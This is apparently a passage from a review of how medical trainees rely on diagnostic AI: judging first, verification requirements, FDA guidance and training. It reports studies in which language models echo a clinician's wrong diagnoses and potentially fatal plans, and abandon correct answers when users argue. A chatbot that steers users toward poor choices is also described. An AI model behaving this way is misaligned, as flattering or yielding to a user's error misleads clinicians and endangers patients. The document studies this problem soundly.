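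Schlicker and colleagues told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it deteriorate. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5% in the first ten cases to 58.3% in the last ten. The unaided answers of participants who judged first stayed about as accurate throughout, but their final answers fell below that level because they gave up correct answers they had already recorded.

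In the last ten cases, participants who judged first scored 12.5 percentage points lower than those who saw the AI first. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for this gap from about 2 points in favour of judging first to about 27 points against it. The result is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, and better evidence against a large benefit.

The claim of 96% accuracy probably explains much of the result. Suppose a trainee is right 75% of the time and believes the claim. If the trainee and the AI make errors independently, they disagree in 27% of cases: 24% where only the trainee is wrong (0.25 × 0.96) and 3% where only the AI is wrong (0.75 × 0.04). Siding with the AI after a disagreement would then be correct 89% of the time (24/27). Judging first showed participants where they disagreed with the AI, but their beliefs about the AI gave them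 reason to side with it.

The participants' confidence ratings fit this explanation. As the AI deteriorated, their confidence in their own unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said so.

Yan gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios, each with four teaching plans and four rationales to choose from. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. Half of the AI recommendations were right, and each of the others contained one deliberate error. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed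 disengagement.

Trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing misleading AI advice copied both parts of the advice in 25.8% of answers, compared with 46.8% among those who saw the advice first. With misleading advice, the accuracy of those who judged first did not differ significantly from that of a third group who worked without AI. When the advice was right, the two AI groups scored almost the same, with 65.2% for those who judged first and 66.2% for those who saw the advice first.

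Judging first did not make participants less confident in the errors they still made. When participants answered wrongly after misleading advice, average confidence was 63% among those who had judged first and 65% among the others. A trainee who still follows bad advice after judging first is therefore no more likely to feel unsure and ask for help.

The form of the AI's advice is a likely reason these two experiments disagree. Its error rate doesn't explain the difference, because the AI was wrong in exactly half the cases in both. The trainee teachers could reread the written evidence and check the AI's written rationale against it. The heart-sound AI gave only one word, so a student who heard a murmur and then read "normal" could replay the recording but had no reasoning to check. If this is right, asking trainees to judge first should work better with written AI explanations than with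 predictions alone, provided they can understand the evidence.

The groups in Yan's experiment also differed in more than the order of events. Those who saw the advice first answered twice, with a neutral prompt to reread the scenario in between. The result therefore applies to the whole procedure, including committing to an answer. It also may not carry over to medicine, because trainee teachers have spent years in classrooms as pupils, while a third-year medical student may never have seen a case of pericarditis.

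In a psychiatric study, Poonsiriwong and colleagues reported that three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues also reported that the benefit depended on the user. The psychiatric study is harder to use because its summary does not give the participants' profession or describe the three methods, so the failure may not apply to recording a diagnosis first.

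Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 lay people, who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards poor choices. Without any safeguard, participants followed the steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment it happened reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it doesn't support the idea that more effort always means more protection.

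### Advice after a first diagnosis or throughout

Many tools show suggestions before the user has made a diagnosis, either placing them beside the patient's record or updating them during the consultation. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with giving advice after a first diagnosis. The study used 82 difficult endocrinology cases and PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then again after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

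| | First-listed diagnosis right |
|---|---|
| **Junior specialists alone (average)** | 34.6% |
| **Junior specialists, AI after their own diagnosis** | 47.6–56.1% |
| **Junior specialists, AI throughout** | 45.1–59.8% |
| **Residents alone (average)** | 23.4% |
| **Residents, AI throughout** | 48.8–62.2% |
| **PULSE alone** | 57.3% |

Junior specialists' accuracy improved by roughly similar amounts whether they diagnosed the case before using the AI, PULSE, or had continuous access to it. Surprisingly, the results of those who diagnosed first matched PULSE's more closely. They and PULSE were either both right or both wrong in at least 85% of cases, while the figure was as low as 63% for one doctor with continuous access.

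Huang and colleagues conclude that continuous access preserved independent judgment. That independence had a drawback, because doctors with continuous access were wrong where PULSE was right in 7.3% to 24.4% of cases, and right where it was wrong in only 3.7% to 17.1%.

The comparison is also very small, and different people used each arrangement. A few doctors who happened to be more sceptical could have produced the whole difference. No residents recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI, so the study doesn't show which order suits trainees. The order may matter less for them than for specialists, because residents working alone were wrong in more than three quarters of these cases, so recording a diagnosis first would have protected few correct answers.

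The junior specialists who judged first were still willing to change their answers. After reading PULSE's output, they corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses. PULSE itself was often wrong on these cases, so the share they left uncorrected doesn't measure how much good advice they rejected.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested continuous display in a more lifelike setting. Thirteen qualified family doctors, with a median of six years' experience, held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these consultations, a tool listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and suggested questions. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the tool.

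With the tool, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations, compared with 40.4% when the tool ran unseen in the background. This second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the trial suggests overreliance but does not establish it.

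In this trial, doctors who hadn't seen the AI's answer made the same mistake as the AI in 40.4% of risky cases. No one in the trial recorded a diagnosis and then saw the AI's answer, but if these doctors had, the answer would have matched their own. Asking for a judgment first can therefore expose an AI error only when the user hasn't already made the same one.

Some of these shared errors may have begun with the doctor. The tool's only input was the conversation, so it could not account for a symptom that the doctor never asked about. Continuous display might help by showing the doctor a suggested question while the patient is still in the room. Advice after the consultation is too late for that, unless the doctor can return to the patient.

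The tool's benefit also depended heavily on how difficult the case was. It raised accuracy by 43.9 percentage points in the most difficult quarter of consultations and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. The researchers defined difficulty by how often the unaided doctors failed in the same trial, so chance results would exaggerate both figures. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests asking trainees for a first judgment on problems they have learned to handle and offering help earlier on unfamiliar ones.

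### The cost when the AI is right

Asking trainees to judge a case before they see the AI's answer can protect correct answers but also entrench wrong ones, so the net effect depends on how often each happens. In an invented example, trainees are right 60% of the time without help. If they see the AI's answer first, wrong advice makes them abandon 30% of the answers they would have got right, and right advice corrects 70% of those they would have got wrong. If they judge first, they abandon only 15%, but right advice corrects only 50%. For simplicity, right advice never spoils a right answer in this example, and wrong advice never corrects a wrong one.

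| | AI's answer first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy when the AI is right** | 60% + (40% × 0.70) = 88% | 60% + (40% × 0.50) = 80% |
| **Accuracy when the AI is wrong** | 60% × 0.70 = 42% | 60% × 0.85 = 51% |
| **Overall, if the AI is right 80% of the time** | 78.8% | 74.2% |

The forcing step raises accuracy by nine points when the AI's advice is wrong, as its designers intended. But it lowers overall accuracy by 4.6 points, because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong and its correct advice improves accuracy less than it would without the step.

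The result changes with the trainee's ability. Let a be unaided accuracy, x the reduction in abandonment and y the reduction in correction. Judging first breaks even when the AI's accuracy is

p = a × x / [a × x + (1 − a) × y].

With the figures above, break-even is 0.09 / 0.17, or about 53%. If the AI is right more often than this, judging first lowers overall accuracy. If x and y are the same for everyone, break-even is 24% for a beginner who is right 30% of the time and 81% for a trainee who is right 85% of the time, so the step suits people who already know the subject fairly well.

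The result also depends on how stubborn people become. If the correction rate fell from 70% to 65% instead of to 50%, judging first would do slightly better, at 79.0%.

Yan's experiment is the only one of these that measured the effect of judging first under both wrong and right AI advice. Judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 1.0 when the advice was right, so it would improve overall accuracy unless the AI were right more than 94% of the time. But the 1-point loss is uncertain. After adjustment for participants' scores before the experiment, the odds ratio under right advice was 0.82, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 4.5 points and lowers the threshold from 94% to about 78%. The lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a loss of about 12 points and a threshold near 57%.

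An AI that is right 80% of the time falls in the middle of that range. The experiment shows clearly that judging first protected trainee teachers from bad advice, but not that it would improve their decisions overall with a reasonably accurate tool.

Students need to learn from a case as well as diagnose it correctly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people retained knowledge from AI recommendations only when they actively considered them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring an independent assessment may help preserve diagnostic skills, though their single-session experiment could not test this. A 4.6-point loss in accuracy would be hard to defend on a ward, where it means more wrong diagnoses, but on practice cases it harms no patient. A student who commits to an answer and then finds out why it was wrong may also remember the reason.

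### When the model sees the trainee's guess

Comparing two opinions is useful only if they are independent. Trainees can easily lose that independence when using a chatbot, because the natural way to give their own judgment first is to type, "I think this is a heart attack. What do you think?" The model then generates its answer from text that already contains the trainee's opinion.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a trainee is right 60% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, on questions with five options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on the right answer in 48% of cases (0.6 × 0.8) and on the same wrong answer in 2% (0.4 × 0.2 / 4). An answer they agree on is therefore right 96% of the time. If the model simply repeats whatever the trainee suggests, they always agree, and the answer is right only 60% of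 the time. The trainee sees the same thing on the screen in both cases. (Real errors overlap more than this, so even honest agreement is worth less than 96%.)

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this echoing in 21 versions of eight models. The researchers gave each model 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps. The prompt told the model to do its own analysis. The researchers wrote the clinicians' input themselves. Some of it was expert, and some was what an inexperienced doctor might produce, with the right diagnosis missing from the list.

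After expert input, the proportion of answers that shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The right diagnosis also appeared 20.4 percentage points more often, but the expert's list contained it, so part of that gain is copying. After wrong input, the right diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average. The effect ranged from almost nothing with Gemini 3 Pro to a 29.8-point drop with GPT-4o, which several of the experiments described earlier used.

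The models also repeated bad plans. Expert raters judged that some of the inexperienced clinician's next steps could cause death, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those steps in at least one of its 20 attempts per case. The trainee would read them as the model's own recommendations. Lopez and colleagues argue that this is harder to detect than open flattery, because the response looks like a separate analysis that happens to contain the same ideas.

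These exchanges were simulated, but the researchers found a similar shift when they ran GPT-4o on data from real collaborations between clinicians and AI. At least three shared diagnoses appeared in 8.3% of its lists before it received the clinician's reasoning and in 79.4% afterwards.

A warning in the prompt can reduce the harm from a clinician's wrong input. Lopez and colleagues tested three warnings: a statement of doubt added to the clinician's input, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning"; a standing instruction that described the user as an inexperienced clinician; and both together. In GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, wrong input had reduced the share of lists containing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and each warning closed that gap. The warnings also largely removed the harm in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the models still benefited from expert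 input.

Such a warning suits trainees because it is usually true. A hospital or medical school could add it to every message automatically, without relying on students to admit doubt. But in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the warnings did little to return the right diagnosis to the top of the list, where a busy trainee looks. GPT-5 echoed 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps without a warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

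Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the attempts. Across all the models, this reduced the average rate of echoing potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps. Running a model 20 times also costs more than running it once, and may take longer.

It is simpler not to show the model the trainee's guess. The interface can store the trainee's diagnosis separately, send only the case to the model, and display the two answers side by side. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's independent list before entering any human reasoning. The trainee can still judge first by writing the diagnosis somewhere the model can't read it.

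Even if the student doesn't share a guess with the model, the guess may still affect how the student describes the case. A student who is sure of a heart attack may describe the ST elevation carefully and leave out that leaning forward eases the pain, and the model will then reach the same conclusion from those selected facts. Sending the model the original notes and test results instead of the student's summary would reduce this problem, though the notes may already include a colleague's suspected diagnosis.

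The trainee may also argue with the model once both answers are on the screen. Lopez and colleagues tested how models respond to a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but it also accepted a correct argument only about a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer more often after a bare assertion (73.9%) than after one with reasons (42.9%). A trainee who wins the argument has therefore learned little about the patient. A better test is to open a new conversation and submit the case again without mentioning either diagnosis.

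## Requiring the trainee to verify the explanation

A verification requirement makes trainees check the AI's reasons before they accept its answer. They might have to open a source, confirm a finding in the patient's record or write a justification. When a trainee's diagnosis differs from the AI's, at least one of them is wrong, and the trainee has to check the AI's reasons to find out which. The requirement helps only if it covers the part of the explanation that is wrong and the trainee knows enough to check that part.

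### Three things to check

Most explanations of a diagnosis contain facts about the patient, general medical claims, and an inference from these to the diagnosis. Trainees can confirm the facts from the patient's record or by asking the patient, and the general claims from a textbook or guideline. They can't confirm the inference this way, because it depends on whether the diagnosis explains this patient's findings better than the alternatives do.

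Written out in full, the chatbot's explanation in the chest-pain case has four steps:

| Step | Kind | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| **"The patient has chest pain."** | Fact about the patient | True, but leaves out that leaning forward eases the pain |
| **"His electrocardiogram shows ST elevation."** | Fact about the patient | True, but leaves out that the elevation is almost everywhere |
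| **"ST elevation indicates heart muscle short of blood."** | General claim | Often true, but ST elevation has other causes |
| **"He is having a heart attack."** | Inference | Does not follow, because pericarditis fits the findings better |

A source link beside the third step would lead to a reliable page that supports what the chatbot said, so the explanation would pass that check. Many of Teng's misleading explanations would also pass, because they reached wrong conclusions from accurate premises.

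A calculation with invented figures shows how little the source has confirmed. Suppose that a heart attack and pericarditis are equally likely at first, and that ST elevation is equally common in both. The finding that the chatbot cites then leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Now suppose the elevation is widespread in 10% of the heart attack patients who have it and 60% of the pericarditis patients who have it, and that leaning forward eases the pain in 10% and 50% of patients respectively. If these two findings are independent within each disease, the odds of a heart attack are

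1 × (10/60) × (10/50) = 1/30.

Pericarditis is now 30 times as likely as a heart attack. The source was accurate about a finding that doesn't separate the two diseases, and the chatbot left out the two findings that do. (A doctor would still test for a heart attack, because missing one can be fatal.)

Other explanations start from a false claim. GPT-4o mini, for example, got a fact about the aneurysm report wrong, and reading the report would have exposed the error. An invented drug dose would be a false general claim, which a link to the drug's label could expose.

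### Forms of required verification

**Source links** help users catch false or outdated general claims and nonexistent references. Opening a link and finding the relevant passage probably takes a minute or two, or much longer if it leads to a whole guideline. Users can soon start to treat the presence of a link as proof, or close the page without reading it. The 46 physicians described earlier resisted incorrect advice much less when it carried a supporting citation. A tool can record that a student opened the page, but not whether the student understood it.

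**Highlighted chart evidence** links each fact in the explanation to the sentence or test result it came from. A trainee can check a highlight in seconds and catch invented symptoms or misread results. But trainees may stop reading the rest of the record. If the tool highlights "ST elevation" and "chest pain", they can more easily miss the note about leaning forward. Also highlighting the findings that the explanation did not use would draw attention to them.

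Highlighting areas of an image can help people who know how to read it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted areas of the image than when it gave only its prediction. They also became more likely to follow right predictions and overrule wrong ones. Jabbour's study of heat maps found no such benefit.

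**A checklist** can cover all three parts of an explanation, for example by asking whether the facts match the record, whether a source supports the general claims and whether another diagnosis fits better. It takes less than a minute if the trainee already knows the answers. It is also the easiest requirement to meet without checking anything, because a trainee can tick a box without doing the check. A question that needs a specific answer, such as "Which finding fits this diagnosis least well?", is harder to answer without thinking.

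**A written justification** requires trainees to connect the findings to the diagnosis in their own words before they accept it. This may take several minutes. Some trainees will notice a gap in the reasoning as they write. Others will paraphrase the AI's explanation or have a chatbot write the justification, which can look thoughtful but repeat the AI's error. Hiding the AI's text during this step would make paraphrasing harder. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested lay people and found that a required written response did not significantly improve on a warning alone.

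**A search for evidence against the answer** is the most direct check on a bad inference. The trainee has to name a finding that the diagnosis doesn't explain, or another diagnosis that would explain that finding. In the chest-pain case, the student could notice the leaning forward and consider pericarditis. This is probably the slowest check, because it can involve rereading the record and looking up unfamiliar diseases. In time, trainees may start typing "none found" without searching. They could also ask the chatbot for objections, but a language model can write a persuasive case against a correct diagnosis, and a trainee who believes it will move from overreliance to underreliance.

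As the AI improves, trainees are likely to become careless about all of these checks sooner, because they will find fewer errors. Suppose a junior doctor consults ten explanations a day, 5% of them wrong, and each required check takes three minutes, or half an hour a day in total. A doctor who catches every error finds one every two days, while a doctor who catches a quarter of them finds one every eight days, or one in 80 checks, and the other 79 checks seem pointless.

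### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is often a choice about effort. People can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, solve the problem themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. They are more likely to check if the explanation makes checking much easier than solving. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much effort as solving. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take about as long as reading the passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is partly why those explanations did not reduce overreliance.

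One study tested the idea on online workers who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the route to that exit highlighted, and the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide). It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25-square mazes. In later experiments, the reductions were larger when explanations were easier to check. A highlighted route, for instance, takes less effort to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". Overreliance also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

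So explanations can help without a forcing step, but errors in a maze are unusually easy to spot. Someone who could not have solved the maze can still see a line crossing a wall, and every wrong route in the experiment contained such an error. The chest-pain explanation has no error that obvious, and noticing what it leaves out takes much the same knowledge as making the diagnosis unaided.

A difficult case should therefore make a trainee more willing to use an explanation only if the explanation is easy to check. Beginners often face a hard case with an explanation that is just as hard to check, and the cost account predicts that many will then accept the answer without checking it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly reports that users defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

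The difference between an expert and a beginner can be very large. If each check takes c minutes, the AI is right with probability p, and the user catches a share d of wrong explanations, the time spent per error caught is

c / [(1 − p) × d].

The table applies this formula to invented figures.

| | Experienced doctor | Trainee |
|---|---|---|
| **Time per check** | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| **Wrong explanations caught** | 80% | 25% |
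| **Time per error caught, AI right 80% of the time** | 6 minutes | 100 minutes |
| **Time per error caught, AI right 95% of the time** | 25 minutes | 400 minutes |

The trainee spends 16 times as long as the experienced doctor for each error caught. With the more accurate AI, catching one error takes the trainee most of a working day. Few people would keep this up on a busy ward, and a hospital might reasonably decide that the time would be better spent with patients.

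Trainees would spend less time checking if they had to verify only the explanations likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of uncertainty flags, the better flag marked 28 explanations, 12 of them wrong. If the trainee checked only those 28, catching each error would take about 47 minutes instead of 100. However, the trainee would not check the eight wrong explanations that weren't flagged.

A tool could also make the inference easier to check by listing every finding in the record and showing whether each leading diagnosis would explain it, with a source for each entry. The row for "pain eases on leaning forward" would count for pericarditis and against a heart attack, and the student could look up that claim. This breaks much of the inference into general claims that the student can check against sources. The list has to come from the record, because a list taken from the AI's explanation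 would leave out whatever the explanation left out.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified specialists test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations. This would spare trainees much of the checking, which they often can't do well. But expert testing mainly shows how reliable a system is in general, and a trainee also needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

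Slow checks are easier to justify on practice cases, where a student who spends five minutes reading about the causes of ST elevation can learn something even if the reading doesn't expose an AI error.

### Judging whether the AI's list contains the diagnosis

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested a simple requirement with 20 physicians at a Japanese university. They were on average in about their sixth or seventh year after graduation, so many were no longer trainees. They read 20 cases based on histories that real patients had entered on a tablet. Each case came with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses, and the physicians had three minutes to name up to three of their own.

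The list contained the final diagnosis in half of the cases, close to the 45% rate in the 381 cases from which the researchers selected them. Half of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. These physicians named the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46.0% for those who were not asked. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the question runs from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13. This is evidence against a large benefit, but a small one remains possible.

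The physicians' judgments about the list were often wrong:

| | Judged to be on the list | Judged to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis was on the list** | 87 | 13 |
| **Diagnosis was missing** | 64 | 36 |

When the diagnosis was missing, physicians noticed only 36 times out of 100. But when they judged that it was missing, they were right 73% of the time (36/49), compared with 58% (87/151) when they judged that it was there. A trainee who doubts an AI's list should therefore ask for help, even without a better diagnosis to offer.

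Physicians named the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases where they had judged the list correctly and in 20.8% of the cases where they had not. Sakamoto and colleagues call accurate judgment of the list a significant contributor to diagnostic accuracy. But a physician who recognises the disease can both name it and see whether it is listed, so the association doesn't show that practice at judging lists would improve diagnosis.

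The likely reason for the lack of benefit is that checking the list was about as hard as solving the case, since physicians could not reliably judge it without working out the diagnosis. The question gave them no source, warning or other help, and answering it used up some of their three minutes. It also didn't make them noticeably more sceptical. Those who answered it put the list's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant.

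### An interactive tool that invites checking

Some tools make the evidence easy to explore and leave users to decide how much to check. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool, AICare, with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, including medical students, residents, senior physicians and two nurses. AICare predicts dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and the risk of preterm birth for women carrying more than one baby.

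AICare plots the patient's risk over successive visits and ranks the test results that contributed most to the prediction. Users can select a result to see its history or point to a visit to see the exact values. A language model adds a written summary. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same records.

Screen recordings from 12 participants showed that the three classed as junior checked less than the nine seniors. Juniors inspected points on the risk curve an average of 0.6 times, compared with 2.1 for seniors, and moved between past trends and current results 0.4 times, compared with 1.7. Juniors also took about a third less time per case with AICare than without it, and seniors took slightly longer, but neither change was statistically significant.

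Zhu and colleagues say the juniors used the tool as a "cognitive scaffold" to organise their analysis. They may have, but they would have behaved the same way if they had accepted the prediction because they didn't know what to check. The reported fall in mental workload, significant among juniors, fits both interpretations.

Accuracy figures are available for eight of the kidney clinicians. Juniors were right in 73.3% of cases without AICare and 60.0% with it, while seniors improved from 56.0% to 80.0%. The three juniors each had five cases in each condition, so their drop is from 11 right answers to nine, which could easily be chance.

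The "junior" label is also doubtful. The paper defines "junior" as having five years' experience or less, but only one of the eight people in the accuracy analysis meets that definition. The study gives reason to worry that beginners make little use of optional checks, but it can't show that AICare made trainees less accurate.

Neither Sakamoto's experiment nor Zhu's compared trainees who had to open sources or write a justification with trainees who did not. The case for these requirements therefore rests mostly on the kinds of error they target. A trial of them would need to report separately how trainees respond to right and wrong explanations.

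### The FDA's test of independent review

Professionals' ability to check a recommendation is central to US regulation of software that supports clinical decisions. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the conditions for this exemption. It is non-binding guidance from 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from 6 January.

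The software has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram tracing. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

The advice on meeting the fourth criterion covers all three parts of an explanation. For facts about the patient, the software should identify the information it needs and point out missing or unexpected data. For general claims, it should identify its sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. For the inference, it should show how it applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. This last recommendation may be hard to meet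 with a language model, because its written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Sakamoto's results show why the chance to review a recommendation may not be enough. The physicians had the patient's history and the full list of diagnoses, yet they missed most of the faulty lists. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, not how often users catch its errors, although the guidance says some developers may need to test usability.

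The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the fourth criterion because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency previously placed this limit under the third criterion and still has not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

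One example in the guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), resembles the chest-pain case. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but it would still oversee the same software as a device if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. The FDA would probably also oversee a tool designed to diagnose heart attacks in an emergency department as a device.

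Another example allows software to offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This assumes that someone has correctly ruled out the alternatives, a step the chatbot got wrong in the chest-pain case.

The guidance defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care. This definition normally excludes medical students, but does not distinguish a licensed first-year resident from a senior cardiologist. Under the guidance, developers should make the basis of a recommendation understandable to the intended user. If a developer specifies that user only as "a physician", it can provide an explanation that the cardiologist could check quickly but the resident could not check.

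## Teaching trainees to appraise AI output

Teaching might help a first-year resident check some of the explanations that a senior doctor can check quickly. Teng and colleagues call for training in appraisal skills after finding that misleading explanations badly affected their students. Such training can cover how AI fails, the steps for checking an answer, and the medical knowledge needed to spot an error. A short course can teach the first two, but medical knowledge takes years to build, and the checks often fail without it.

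### What a short course can supply

A student who has learned that language models can give good reasons for wrong answers still has no way to tell which answers to doubt. In the chest-pain case, the student knows that "heart attack" might be wrong, but the same is true of every other answer the chatbot gives.

Facts about a particular tool's errors are more useful. The dental AI tested in Amsterdam missed 45% of lesions but almost never raised a false alarm. A student who knew this could mostly accept its marks and look harder at the surfaces it left unmarked. Teaching this would take a minute, but somebody first has to measure the tool's errors, which is much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject.

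Harvard Medical School's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors* bases a checking routine on evidence-based medicine, which teaches doctors to judge the research behind a treatment. Learners first verify the source of a claim, then ask what kind of study it was, how large and well controlled it was, and how widely its results apply. In *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, Colson and Ballard (2026) propose a framework for verifying AI output claim by claim.

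Students could probably learn the steps of such a routine in an afternoon. But the routine, like a source link, would not show them what the chatbot left out in the chest-pain case.

Students who catch errors seem to rely on their medical knowledge. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked 148 final-year students at Imperial College London to judge GPT-3.5's answers to exam questions and give their reasons. Of the accurate reasons, 62% referred to a specific pathology test, 24% to a blood marker and 14% to a symptom. Of the students who answered a question about "clinical prompt engineering", the skill of wording medical requests to a model, only 5% knew the term.

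*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, shows a similar pattern. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by about the same amount for students (13.0 percentage points) as for all participants, students included (13.4). Incorrect feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the 4.8-point drop for the whole group.

Even long experience only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez reports a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

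### Trained physicians who were still misled

In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources.

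The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them. Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did.

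| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Score for the top diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each flawed case. On the same assumption, the average score for the top diagnosis in the flawed cases would be about 62%, since 62% and 90.5% average 76%. The physicians therefore resisted many of the errors, whereas Khanna's students put only 9% on the right drug after a wrong recommendation with an explanation. The comparison is rough because some physicians never consulted the AI and the tasks differed.

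The trial's main score may measure reasoning less than its name suggests. The trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, *Trust or Verify* (2025), gave the top diagnosis at most two points, the same as each good next step. The entry that MedPath copied during recruitment gave the top diagnosis up to 18 points and each good next step one point. If the published score used these later weights, a physician who named the wrong diagnosis lost most of the points, however sensible the rest of the answer was.

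The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by plausible errors after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the training prevented almost half the loss. They might also have lost 14, in which case it had no effect, or fewer, if a course on prompting and capabilities made doctors more comfortable with the tool. The group's later traffic-light trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only trained physicians.

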